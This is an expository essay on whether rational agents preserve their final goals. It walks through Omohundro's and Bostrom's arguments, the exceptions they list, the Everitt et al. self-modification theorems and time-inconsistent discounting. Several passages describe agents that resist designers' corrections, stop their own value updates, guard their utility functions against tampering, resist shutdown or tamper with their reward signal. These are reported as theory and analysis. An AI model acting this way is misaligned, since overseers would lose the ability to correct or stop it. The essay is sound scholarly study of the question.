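# When a Rational Agent Would Want Its Own Goals Changed

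## Why rational agents are expected to protect their goals

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to keep its goals and resist anything that would replace them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system would show this tendency, whatever it was designed to do. The argument is that a capable agent can foresee that it will stop working toward its current goals if they are replaced. Later writers usually adopt the wording that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave this argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. Both also described circumstances in which an agent would deliberately change its goals, and economists have long studied another that neither listed.

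### Goals, utility and convergence

An agent is anything that chooses its actions by their likely results, and can be a person, a firm or a piece of software. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. For someone saving money to see the northern lights, saving is an instrumental goal, and they would happily stop if a friend paid for the trip. A favourite example of Omohundro's is a robot whose only final goal is to win games of chess. If the robot buys chess books, it buys them because they help it win.

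Most agents care about more than one thing and have to trade one against another. Economists describe these trade-offs with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the chess robot, the number could be the count of games won. It doesn't have to measure pleasure or any other feeling.

Agents seldom know for certain what an action will cause, so the standard theory ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the robot has time for 100 games and wins 60% of those it plays. It could instead spend the time of ten games studying a new opening, which has a 50% chance of raising its win rate to 80% and otherwise changes nothing. Studying leads to either 72 or 54 wins from the remaining 90 games, for an expected utility of 63. Playing all 100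 games has an expected utility of 60, so the robot studies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it has rivals developed in response to difficult cases such as infinite value and risk aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it as a minimal account of rationality, which requires an agent's attitudes to fit together but doesn't require its values to be good. An agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on a beach can therefore be rational under the theory.

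Bostrom also separates intelligence from values. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, we can infer very little about a system's goals from its intelligence. We can still make some predictions, because a few things are useful for almost any goal. The sand counter and the chess robot have entirely different final goals, yet each will achieve more if it continues to exist and has plenty of computing power. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the general claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. He lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals unaltered, which Gallow calls "desire preservation" in *Instrumental Convergence?*.

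These two theses have become the usual starting point for guesses about the aims of very advanced AI. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) calls them "the best and pretty much only game in town", and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) still uses the label "orthodox" for the argument that instrumental convergence would lead an AI to resist shutdown. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will seek power.

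### The book lover and the arsonist

Omohundro begins with self-improvement. A capable system can change its own software or hardware as well as act on the world, and changes to itself have unusually lasting effects. A faster algorithm helps with everything the system does afterwards. But a mistake that subtly alters its goals would also affect all its later actions, and would make them worse as judged by its current goals. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before they modify anything.

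He also expects them to write their goals down. Designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated program. The system can foresee that its later versions will also want to modify themselves, and a goal that nobody has stated clearly could easily get lost. Stating it clearly means making it consistent, and he uses ideas from economics to explain why. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It can drive in circles for ever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Opponents can exploit such preferences for profit. He argues that a system that finds and removes these weaknesses ends up behaving as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function.

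Once a system has a utility function, it has reason to protect that function. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who rewrites its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would set out to destroy its own collection. He suggests that this could be a fate far worse than death, and by the agent's original standard it literally is, because destroying the agent would only leave the books without a keeper, whereas changing its goals makes it try to burn them.

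Omohundro predicts that a rational agent will harden its hardware against tampering. It will keep copies of its utility function in several places, so that no single accident can wipe it out, and use error-correcting codes to detect and repair accidental damage. To guard against deliberate tampering, it will use encryption, or hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of the data that no longer matches if anyone alters the original. It will be most careful while modifying itself, because it is then open to change by design. Omohundro compares this danger to Trojan programs that pose as system updates, which have got past the defences of protected software environments such as Java.

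Even someone who isn't an enemy can threaten an agent's goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. He imagines someone trying to make the chess robot play checkers as well, which the robot resists because it would play less chess. Using the numbers above, a robot that gave half its time to checkers could expect about 30 chess wins instead of 60. The new utility function would give it credit for the checkers games, but the robot decides whether to accept the change using the old one, which gives them none.

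Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody would normally say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves many human purposes. The argument needs a system that can foresee the results of a change and ranks those results by its current goals. It doesn't depend on the system feeling attached to those goals.

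### Bostrom's version

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to act to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, which gives it an instrumental reason now to prevent their alteration. The agent need not value constancy for its own sake, and other considerations may outweigh this reason. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later treated the question formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

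He confines the argument to final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns, and it should. If the chess robot discovers that its new opening loses to strong players, it should drop the opening because it still wants to win. Much of what looks like a change of goals is of this kind. A student who gives up medicine for law may have wanted the same thing from both, such as a secure income, in which case no final goal has changed.

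Bostrom claims that goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival. The opposite seems true of people, but he says this is because survival is usually among their final goals. Software might be able to move between machines or make exact duplicates of itself. Such an agent wants someone to be around later who will work for its goals, and a duplicate can do this as well as the original. Losing one body therefore matters little to it, but if the body survived with different goals, there could be no one left to work for the original ones. He suggests that it may sometimes make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies, memories or abilities. Omohundro is slightly more cautious about duplicates. He expects copies usually to go on protecting themselves, because each will be surer of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the others'.

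Some philosophers reject this argument. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent is not irrational for abandoning a goal, because doing so does not make it neglect a means that any of its goals requires. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a comment, defends that view but grants that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely. Bostrom's modest formulation therefore mostly holds. An agent that looks ahead usually has a reason to keep its goals, whether or not dropping them would be irrational.

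### The two lists of exceptions

The word "usually" allows for exceptions. Omohundro names three situations in which a rational system might try to change its utility function, and Bostrom names four factors that can lead an agent to change its final goals. The two lists overlap considerably.

| Source of the change | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The goal concerns the agent's own goals | A utility function about itself: the agent's utility is the total time for which the function inside it is zero, so it does best by setting that function to zero. | Preferences about its own goals: the agent has a final goal of becoming the type of agent that acts from certain values, such as compassion. |
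| The goal takes up resources | Storage: the function fills much of the agent's memory, and the agent deletes a part it does not expect to use. | Storage costs: keeping or processing part of the function costs a lot compared with the chance that it will ever matter, so the agent discards that part. |
| Others can find out what the goal is | Credible threats: the agent adds a desire for revenge, even at a cost to itself, and reveals it to an opponent as a deterrent. | Social signaling: the agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. |
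| Others care what the goal is | Not listed | Social preferences: other agents have wishes about its goals, and it changes them to satisfy or frustrate those wishes. |

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short 2008 conference talk, Omohundro credits the case of credible threats to the researcher Carl Shulman, whom Bostrom cites for social signaling. Omohundro says his three cases all arise because a utility function has to exist physically, for instance in a memory chip. A physical thing can take up space, be seen by someone else, or be what a goal is about.

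Bostrom's footnotes describe two further cases. An agent that replaces its basic account of what exists may have to restate its goals in the new terms. And an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt a final goal of helping them, because doing so would be evidence that they will do the same. Bostrom adds that the second agent could get an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it had the goal.

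Omohundro later described bargains that don't fit neatly into either list. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. One that has lost a war would rather take on new goals that keep some of its old ones than be completely destroyed. A criminal system might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to stay out of prison. In each case, the system accepts the change because refusing would serve its old goals even less.

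Neither list includes time inconsistency. In economics, the term means ranking two dated options one way in advance and the other way when the time comes, without learning anything new. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day they would take the $100 instead of waiting one more day for the $110. A person who foresees this reversal has a reason to want her later preferences changed, even though nobody has tampered with them.

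### How rare the exceptions are

Omohundro thinks these three cases are rare. In the talk he calls the self-referring utility function "very obscure", the storage case "probably not so likely", and all three "odd cases". His paper gives reasons for the first two. Designers want to direct what a system does in the world, so they have little use for a goal about the contents of its own memory. A utility function will normally need only a small share of a system's resources, and deleting part of it is risky because changing circumstances can make a remote possibility likely. He gives no comparable reason for expecting credible threats to be rare. He calls that case "more interesting" and says the difficulty is that the agent must reveal the change in a way its opponent will believe.

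In 2013 Omohundro took a firmer view, describing the situations in which systems will want to change their utility functions as "rare and artificial". He then immediately discussed bargains made under poverty, defeat and threat of prison. His description fits a utility function that refers to itself, but it is much harder to apply to debt or defeat, which are fairly common wherever agents compete.

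Bostrom gives no estimate. He writes only that an agent may change its goals when one of his factors is "significant", and leaves open how often that will be. His convergence thesis can live with this, since it covers a wide range of goals and situations and never claimed to cover all of them. Neither author counted cases or measured anything, so their views on frequency are judgments about imagined agents, and an agent's own circumstances are a better guide than a general impression of rarity. For any particular agent, the questions to ask are these:

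1. Would the change do better by the goals the agent has now, after costs?
2. Does the agent's ranking of its options reverse as time passes?
3. Can others read the agent's goals, and would they treat it differently if the goals changed?
4. Where would repeated changes lead, if each new set of goals decides on the next?
5. What does it cost to store the goal, and how likely is the agent to need it?
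6. Does the agent have preferences about its own preferences?
7. Would something short of a new goal, such as a binding contract, do just as well?

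## How to judge a change of goals

Omohundro's chess robot turned down checkers because it judged the offer by the goal it already had. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a machine that makes paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. By the same standard, it has to work out which choice would lead to more paperclips.

### The current-goal test

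The current-goal test turns that question into a rule. Let U1 be the agent's present utility function, U2 the proposed one, and c the cost of switching, measured in units of U1. The agent should adopt U2 only if

E[U1 | switch to U2] − c > E[U1 | keep U1]

Here E means expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the value the agent expects, by its present standards, from a future in which it pursues U2. The agent needs to know U2 to predict what it would do after the switch, but it doesn't use U2 to evaluate the outcome.

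The offer of checkers fails even if installing the new goal takes no time, because the robot would expect 30 chess wins instead of 60. Now suppose the offer also includes a faster computer, which would let the robot play 300 games instead of 100. Half of those, 150, would be chess, so at a 60% win rate the robot could expect 90 chess wins. If installing the new goal uses up time worth 5 wins, the robot can still expect 85, which is more than 60, so the change passes.

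Two utility functions have no common scale. Multiplying every number in a utility function by a thousand leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. If an agent used each function to score its own future, comparing E[U2 | switch] with E[U1 | keep], it would accept any goal whose utility function used large enough numbers.

The term c covers the effort of making the change and the risk of getting it wrong. The inequality is strict, so the agent has no reason to switch when the two sides are equal.

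A threat can also make a change pass. In the same 2021 discussion of the paperclip maker, a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. Suppose the captor will melt down a million existing paperclips unless the machine obeys, and the machine will never make another paperclip either way. Obeying is then worth a million paperclips more than refusing.

This case also shows a gap in the current-goal test, which specifies the utility function used to score outcomes but not how an agent should form its expectations. The captor might never have issued an ultimatum if it had expected a refusal, and theories of rational choice differ on whether that should matter. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for. Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output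 of a rule that others may have predicted. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes the disagreement as mostly remote from practical decisions today but possibly crucial for understanding a future superintelligent AI.

### A model in which each action picks the next goal

Everitt and colleagues check Omohundro's argument mathematically. They start from a standard model in which an agent acts, its environment returns a percept (whatever the agent then observes, such as a chess position), and the agent acts again. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from everything that has happened so far.

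At each step, the utility function assigns a value between 0 and 1 to the history so far. The agent adds up these values, multiplying each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so later values count less. If γ is 0.9, a value of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now and 0.81 if it comes two steps from now. The highest possible total, from a value of 1 at every step, is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

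Adding self-modification to the model gives every action two parts, an outward move and a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. An agent that wants to keep its goals picks the same function again. In a parallel version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly. The two versions are closely related because any policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 point when the latest action matches the policy and 0 otherwise.

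The agents in this model can make any change to themselves at any time. Real agents have fewer opportunities, but that only helps the argument, since an agent that declines every possible change would also decline when offered fewer changes. The model also assumes that agents know which actions will modify them and how. This is a more serious simplification, and Everitt and colleagues name it as the next assumption to relax.

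They also assume modification independence. If two histories have the same outward actions and percepts, and differ only in what the agent did to its own goals, then the agent's utility function gives them the same score and the agent expects the same percepts to follow. The agent's goals therefore affect its utility and the world's response only through the actions they lead it to take.

Everitt and colleagues call the part about percepts mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly well protected. They had a practical reason for the part about utility. A designer who feared self-modification could add a penalty for it to the utility function, but some modifications are useful, such as new code that produces the same behaviour with less computing time. It would be hard to write a penalty that exempted the useful modifications and covered all the others, so they wanted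 to know whether an agent would behave well without one.

### Three ways to value the future

In this model, Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent according to which utility function the agent uses to score its future and who it expects to be choosing its actions then.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the goals it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present goals, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. Designers typically get an ignorant agent if they treat the machine as separate from the world it acts on. A realistic agent also uses its present goals, but correctly predicts that its modified version will choose its later actions. In effect, it applies the current-goal test at every step.

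Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves and receives a description of the board, along with a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its moves are legal and who has won. Its initial utility function is that reward. The agent then finds a bug in the interface. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

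The paper gives no figures for this case, so suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns an average of 0.8 points per step with its goal intact. After the rewrite, it has no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones and earns only 0.1 per step by the original function. Over the whole future, a steady 0.8 per step is worth 8 points, 0.1 is worth 1, and 1 is worth 10.

| Agent | Goals that score the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting | Choice |
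|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | 8 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 8 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent expects 10 points if it types the command and 8 if it doesn't, so it types the command. The realistic agent expects only 1 point from typing it, so it leaves the bug alone. The ignorant agent uses the right goals, but it imagines that it would go on playing good chess after the rewrite. It therefore sees no difference between the options and may type the command by accident. If it does, it ends up with 1 point by its original goals, just as the hedonistic agent does.

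### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic agent's choice to every environment. A policy of always installing the "always 1" function is optimal for such an agent because it collects a full point at every future step. Those points add up to 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more. The agent's later behaviour is harder to predict. It might not care whether anyone shuts it down, or it might care only about surviving to keep collecting full points. Everitt and colleagues worry most about the second possibility, because such an agent could be difficult to stop.

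Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. Two policies can make the same moves but install different successors at one step. Under modification independence, the agent predicts the same percepts and assigns the same utility in both cases. It also expects its current policy to make all later moves, so it calculates the same total utility for both policies. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid damaging itself at any step.

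Theorem 16 formalizes Omohundro's claim. It concerns a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy and can replace its policy as often as it likes. At every later step, the agent's current policy will choose an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one its original policy would have chosen.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and now installs a successor that would respond badly to at least one possible percept. The agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero, so even one bad response lowers the expected total. If the chess agent's successor played perfectly except in one position, which had a 1% chance of coming up and would then lose it 2 points, the expected loss would be 0.02 points. The successor has no advantage to offset even this small loss, so keeping the original policy would have been strictly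 better, and an agent that chooses optimally would have kept it. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

The theorem permits harmless changes. The chess agent could halve every number in its utility function, or rewrite its code to run differently, as long as it kept choosing equally good moves. The theorem also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so it would make no difference if a successor had terrible plans for a position its own moves will never lead to.

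An earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) came close to this. He also has the agent choose an action and a successor together, and he defines its policy as the one that picks the best pair at every step. His Proposition 4 is that this policy will always choose itself as its successor. If another policy did strictly better after some history, it would have to do better after at least one possible observation. But the original policy already picks the best available pair after every observation, so no other policy can do strictly better.

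Hibbard assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, since it would otherwise have no reason to make the effort. This makes his result weaker than it looks. If several choices tie for best and only some of them leave the agent unmodified, his rule tells the agent to pick one that does, so he proves only that an optimal agent can refrain from changing itself. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that every optimal choice is still harmless. They also point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent rates all its choices equally, so the tie-breaking rule alone would keep it safe, although it has no idea what a rewrite would do to it.

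Another result in the paper's appendix is the most useful for judging exceptions. It proves that a policy which modifies the agent has the same value as one that makes the same outward moves and modifies nothing. This follows from modification independence, since percepts and utility depend only on those moves. The agent could therefore keep U1, act as a U2 agent would, and gain everything it could gain by adopting U2.

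Goal preservation can still be bad for the designer. A realistic agent protects U1 even if the designer wrote it badly and wants to correct it. If the designer meant the agent to learn its values gradually by updating its utility function, the agent will want to modify itself so that the updates stop. It may also stop trying random actions, because such exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

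### Why wireheading is not an exception

The chess agent's rewrite resembles what writers on AI often call wireheading. Hibbard traces the word to an experiment in which rats neglected to eat so that they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. The word covers two different things, and neither is an exception to goal preservation, though the word can suggest a very large one, that any clever enough agent would eventually give up its goals for something easier.

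The rewrite, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic self-modification, fails the current-goal test because it scores 1 point, while not rewriting scores 8. The 10 points that attract the hedonistic agent come from the new utility function, which the test doesn't use.

Someone could reply that the hedonistic agent never cared about chess, and that its goal was always to have a utility function that returned high numbers. If so, the rewrite does serve its goal, but that goal hasn't changed, and we described U1 wrongly at the start. Such a goal is about the agent's own goals, so it belongs with the utility functions about themselves that Omohundro listed.

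The other is tampering with the reward, for which Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading". Suppose the chess agent leaves its utility function alone and alters the chess program so that it reports a win at every step. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time, for a total of 10, and this time the points count under U1, because U1 was defined as the reward received. A realistic agent would readily do this, and Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule it out. This is a serious problem for the designer, but the agent has kept its goal and found an easy way to achieve it.

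Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. He wants his own dogs to be happy, for example, and he judges whether they are from everything he knows about them, so he would avoid any delusion about their condition. In one of his worked examples, an agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts a variable that takes one of two values. It can be right 87.5% of the time by watching the variable, but if it replaces its observations with ones of its own making, it has to guess and is right only half the time. It therefore chooses to keep watching. He shows this for two simple examples and does not claim a general proof.

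### Which assumption each exception breaks

If the theorems held without conditions, no realistic agent would ever have reason to adopt a different goal. Each exception that Omohundro and Bostrom list must therefore violate one of the model's assumptions, and so must time inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues don't discuss the exceptions in these terms, so the matching of exceptions to assumptions below is this report's own analysis of their model.

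| What the model assumes | What breaks the assumption |
|---|---|
| The world responds only to what the agent does. | Others respond to the goals themselves. This covers credible threats, social signaling, social preferences, and bargains or ultimatums that demand a new goal. |
| Utility depends only on moves and percepts. | The agent cares which goals it has, as when it wants to be an agent that acts from compassion. |
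| Storing and using a utility function costs nothing. | The function takes up memory or computing time that the agent could use for something else. |
| The agent discounts each further step of delay by the same factor. | The agent has a present bias, so its later choices can go against its earlier plans even though nobody has touched its goals. |

The first two rows together make up modification independence. The storage assumption is easier to miss because Everitt and colleagues never state it. Their agents can install any utility function in the model and work out the best action for it without using any memory or time. Hibbard's proposition explicitly requires two of the other assumptions, a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read the agent's program nor write to it.

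In a variation on the chess example, the other players read the agent's code and refuse most games with an agent that cares only about winning. If the agent keeps its goal, it finds an opponent a quarter of the time and earns 0.2 points per step, for a total value of 2. If it adopted a utility function that also included fair play, it would always find an opponent. It would pass up a few unfair wins but earn 0.7 points per step, for a total value of 7. The change passes the current-goal test as long as making it reduces that total by less than 5.

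The proof of Theorem 16 fails because it assumes that the original policy and its successor will meet the same percepts with the same probabilities. Here the successor plays each position slightly worse by the standards of U1, but it gets to play far more of them.

If the other players can't read the code and judge the agent only by what it does, it could play fairly, get its games and earn the same 7 points without changing its goal or giving anything up for a rewrite. Similarly, if the person offering the robot a faster computer only wants it to play checkers, it can play checkers and still care about nothing but chess. It has to change its goal only if the person insists that the goal itself change, or doesn't trust the robot to keep playing once it has the computer.

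Anyone proposing an exception should therefore explain why a change of behaviour wouldn't be enough. The broken assumption explains this, but it doesn't show that the change of goals is worth making. That still depends on how much the agent would gain or lose. The other players might care so little about the agent's motives that it would gain nothing from the new goal.

### The timing objection

All of this assumes that a rational agent judges its future by its current goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality much as they define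 means-rationality.

Bostrom and Omohundro need means-rationality because they want to predict how agents will behave when their final goals could be almost anything. If they also assumed ends-rationality, an agent might examine its final goal, find no good reason for it and give it up. Predictions about goal preservation would then depend on which goals can survive examination, a question the orthogonality thesis is usually taken to leave aside.

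Southan, Ward and Semler then ask when an agent that drops its goal is means-irrational. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops, leaving it half-painted.

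On the first day Marian had the goal and worked on it. On the second day she did nothing for the goal, but she no longer had it, and means-rationality doesn't require anyone to pursue a goal they don't have. The three philosophers conclude that she was never means-irrational.

Their conclusion is easier to accept on the "wide-scope" reading of instrumental rationality, which forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending the means. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he must kill his rival to do so, but doesn't intend to kill him. He can become consistent by planning the murder or by giving up power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes the objection that this reading treats the two ways out as symmetrical. A person who drops an end whenever the means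 become inconvenient doesn't seem fully rational.

#### Replies and answers

Critics answered the argument in online discussions of the paper. The most direct reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps that goal. She therefore fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has.

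Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will lack the means you need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. On the second day, when Marian fails to finish the wall, finishing it is no longer her goal, so she never fails at a goal she has.

The critics respond that this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it, and that only failing to take the means is irrational. They seem to be right. If Marian had given away her only ladder on the first day, the wall would also have stayed unfinished on the second, and everyone would place her mistake on the first day. The exception for goals needs more support than the fact that Marian no longer has the goal when she leaves the wall unfinished, because the complaint is about what she did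 before then.

Another reply is that the argument fits only extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips exist after its next action. It can make ten paperclips and keep its goal, or make ten paperclips and start caring about cakes. It has no reason to prefer either. But if it cares about how many paperclips it will make over its lifetime, it will keep its goal, since an agent that cares about cakes won't make any more paperclips. Planning only two steps ahead is normally enough to produce this preference.

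Southan answers that short-sightedness is irrelevant because the argument isn't about a particular utility function and doesn't predict what an agent will do. He also rejects a suggestion that the paper merely rediscovers Theorem 14. A hedonistic agent changes its goal because it expects to gain from doing so, whereas Marian gains nothing. He claims only that she doesn't fail at any goal she still has, so she doesn't violate means-rationality.

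Some critics think the disagreement is about what a goal is. They would hesitate to call something an agent's goal if the agent doesn't care at all whether it is achieved. On their view, having a goal involves being disposed to make choices that bring it about, including the choice of whether to keep the goal. Southan prefers a broader definition, on which a goal is any end the agent intends to bring about. He says we shouldn't assume a superintelligence will care about things the way people do, since the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to cover very alien agents too.

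He also accepts that people may have further reasons to keep their goals. Someone who drops a goal makes a mistake about their own interests if dropping it would make their life go worse, but an AI without well-being couldn't make that mistake. He finds it plausible that AI systems built to resemble people would protect their goals, but that would be a prediction about how such systems are likely to turn out, and wouldn't follow from rationality alone.

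#### "Need not keep" and "has reason to change"

Even if the timing objection succeeded in full, it would show only that a rational agent need not keep its goals, not that any agent has a reason to change them. If a finished blue wall is worth 1 to Marian and an unfinished one is worth 0, keeping the goal gets her 1 and dropping it gets her 0. Her change of goals therefore fails the current-goal test, however we settle the argument about the button. Southan, Ward and Semler deny only that failing the test would make her irrational.

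So the objection adds no new exception to the list. In every listed exception, changing its goals helps the agent achieve the goals it has now. For example, the player that adopts fair play gains 5 points, before deductions, as measured by its original utility function.

The objection does challenge the inference that a rational agent will protect its goals. Everitt and colleagues made a similar point. Their hedonistic agent maximises expected value as consistently as their realistic one, but it abandons its goal as soon as it can. Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to this agent, because it doesn't judge a change by its current goals.

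Many agents may still judge changes that way, even if they aren't required to. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He finds that even if those desires were chosen at random, instrumental rationality would bias Sia's choices towards preserving them.

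## Does the agent's ranking reverse as time passes?

The agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorems use exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for every further step of delay. This makes an agent impatient, but it never makes the agent change its mind merely because a date has come closer. Most other ways of discounting do, so an agent that uses one can expect its later self to overturn its plans.

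### Discounting at a constant rate

Suppose an agent can have either 10 units on day 10 or 15 units on day 11, where a unit is an amount of utility that the agent gets on the day itself. Its discount factor δ is 0.9. On day 0, the 10 units are worth 10 × 0.9^10, or 3.49, to the agent and the 15 units are worth 15 × 0.9^11, or 4.71. On day 10, they are worth 10 and 13.5. The 15 units are worth 1.35 times as much as the 10 on both days, because the rewards are always one day apart. So the agent plans on day 0 to wait for the 15 units, and on day 10 it still prefers to wait.

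The economist Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period and can reconsider the plan at any time. He showed that even when circumstances turn out exactly as expected, the person can count on confirming the original plan only if the discount rate is constant.

His result concerns discounting by distance from the present, which he distinguishes from caring about a particular date. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason won't get stronger as September approaches. But if he gives the champagne less weight because it is months away, the weight will rise as the months pass. Only discounting by distance can lead a person to reject an earlier plan.

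The usual theory of rational choice doesn't require a constant discount rate. Paul Samuelson, who introduced exponential discounting in 1937, called his assumptions arbitrary. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that an agent can meet economists' definition of rationality without discounting at a constant rate. At each moment the agent can rank all its options without contradiction and choose the one it ranks highest, even if it will rank them differently tomorrow. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, argues that other forms of discounting are often rational. If so, we can't defend the prediction that rational agents will preserve their goals by calling agents whose rankings reverse irrational.

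### Present bias

The simplest alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). The weight halves over the first day but falls by only a twelfth between the tenth day and the eleventh. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* reports that research on animals and people led psychologists to conclude that actual discounting has roughly this shape.

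Laibson himself used a formula that is easier to work with, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the interests of the next:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the utility the agent gets in period t, and Uₜ is the value it places, in period t, on that period and all later ones. The factor δ discounts each further period at a constant rate, as before. The factor β reduces the weight of all future periods once, by the same proportion. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. If β is less than 1, the agent has a present bias. Today, it gives the day after tomorrow δ times the weight it gives tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, it gives the following day only βδ times the weight it gives the current day.

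The table applies each kind of discounting to the choice between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 11.

| Discounting | Values on day 0 | Values on day 10 | Does the ranking reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 3.49 and 4.71 | 10 and 13.5 | No |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | 0.91 and 1.25 | 10 and 7.5 | Yes |
| Present-biased, β = 0.5 and δ = 1 | 5 and 7.5 | 10 and 7.5 | Yes |

On day 0, the present-biased agent intends to wait for the 15 units, but on day 10 it takes the 10. Beforehand it gives both days the same weight, but once day 10 arrives, it gives that day double weight. Its ranking reverses whenever the later reward is between 10 and 20 units. It would never wait for a reward below that range and would always wait for one above it.

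The same reversal happens with unpleasant tasks. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of tedious work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect almost everyone to choose the seven hours if asked in February, but most to put the work off if asked on 1 April. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, the two tasks feel like 3.5 and 4 hours in February, but 7 and 4 hours on 1 April.

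### What the agent would pay to lose its bias

On day 0, someone offers the present-biased agent a rewrite that will set β to 1 from day 1 onwards. If the agent declines, it will take the 10 units on day 10, which are worth 5 to it now. If it accepts, its later self will wait for the 15 units on day 11, which are worth 7.5 now. The rewrite therefore passes the current-goal test if it costs less than 2.5 units on day 0. If the agent could pay on day 11, it would give up as much as 5 of the 15 units, because it values a unit on that day at only half a unit now.

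Unless the day-0 agent can bind its later self in some other way, it has to change what that self wants. It can decide on day 0 to wait, but the day-10 agent makes the choice, using the goals it has by then. So deciding to behave differently isn't enough, though it would be for a chess player whose opponents judge only its moves.

The agent has no such reason to remove the bias from today's choices. Suppose it could also have 10 units now or 15 tomorrow. It takes the 10, since 15 units tomorrow are worth only 7.5 to it. A rewrite that took effect immediately would make it wait, and it would lose 2.5 units by its present standard. The agent therefore wants to become patient starting tomorrow. Strotz noticed the same thing in people who resolve to save more from next month or to give up smoking after the weekend.

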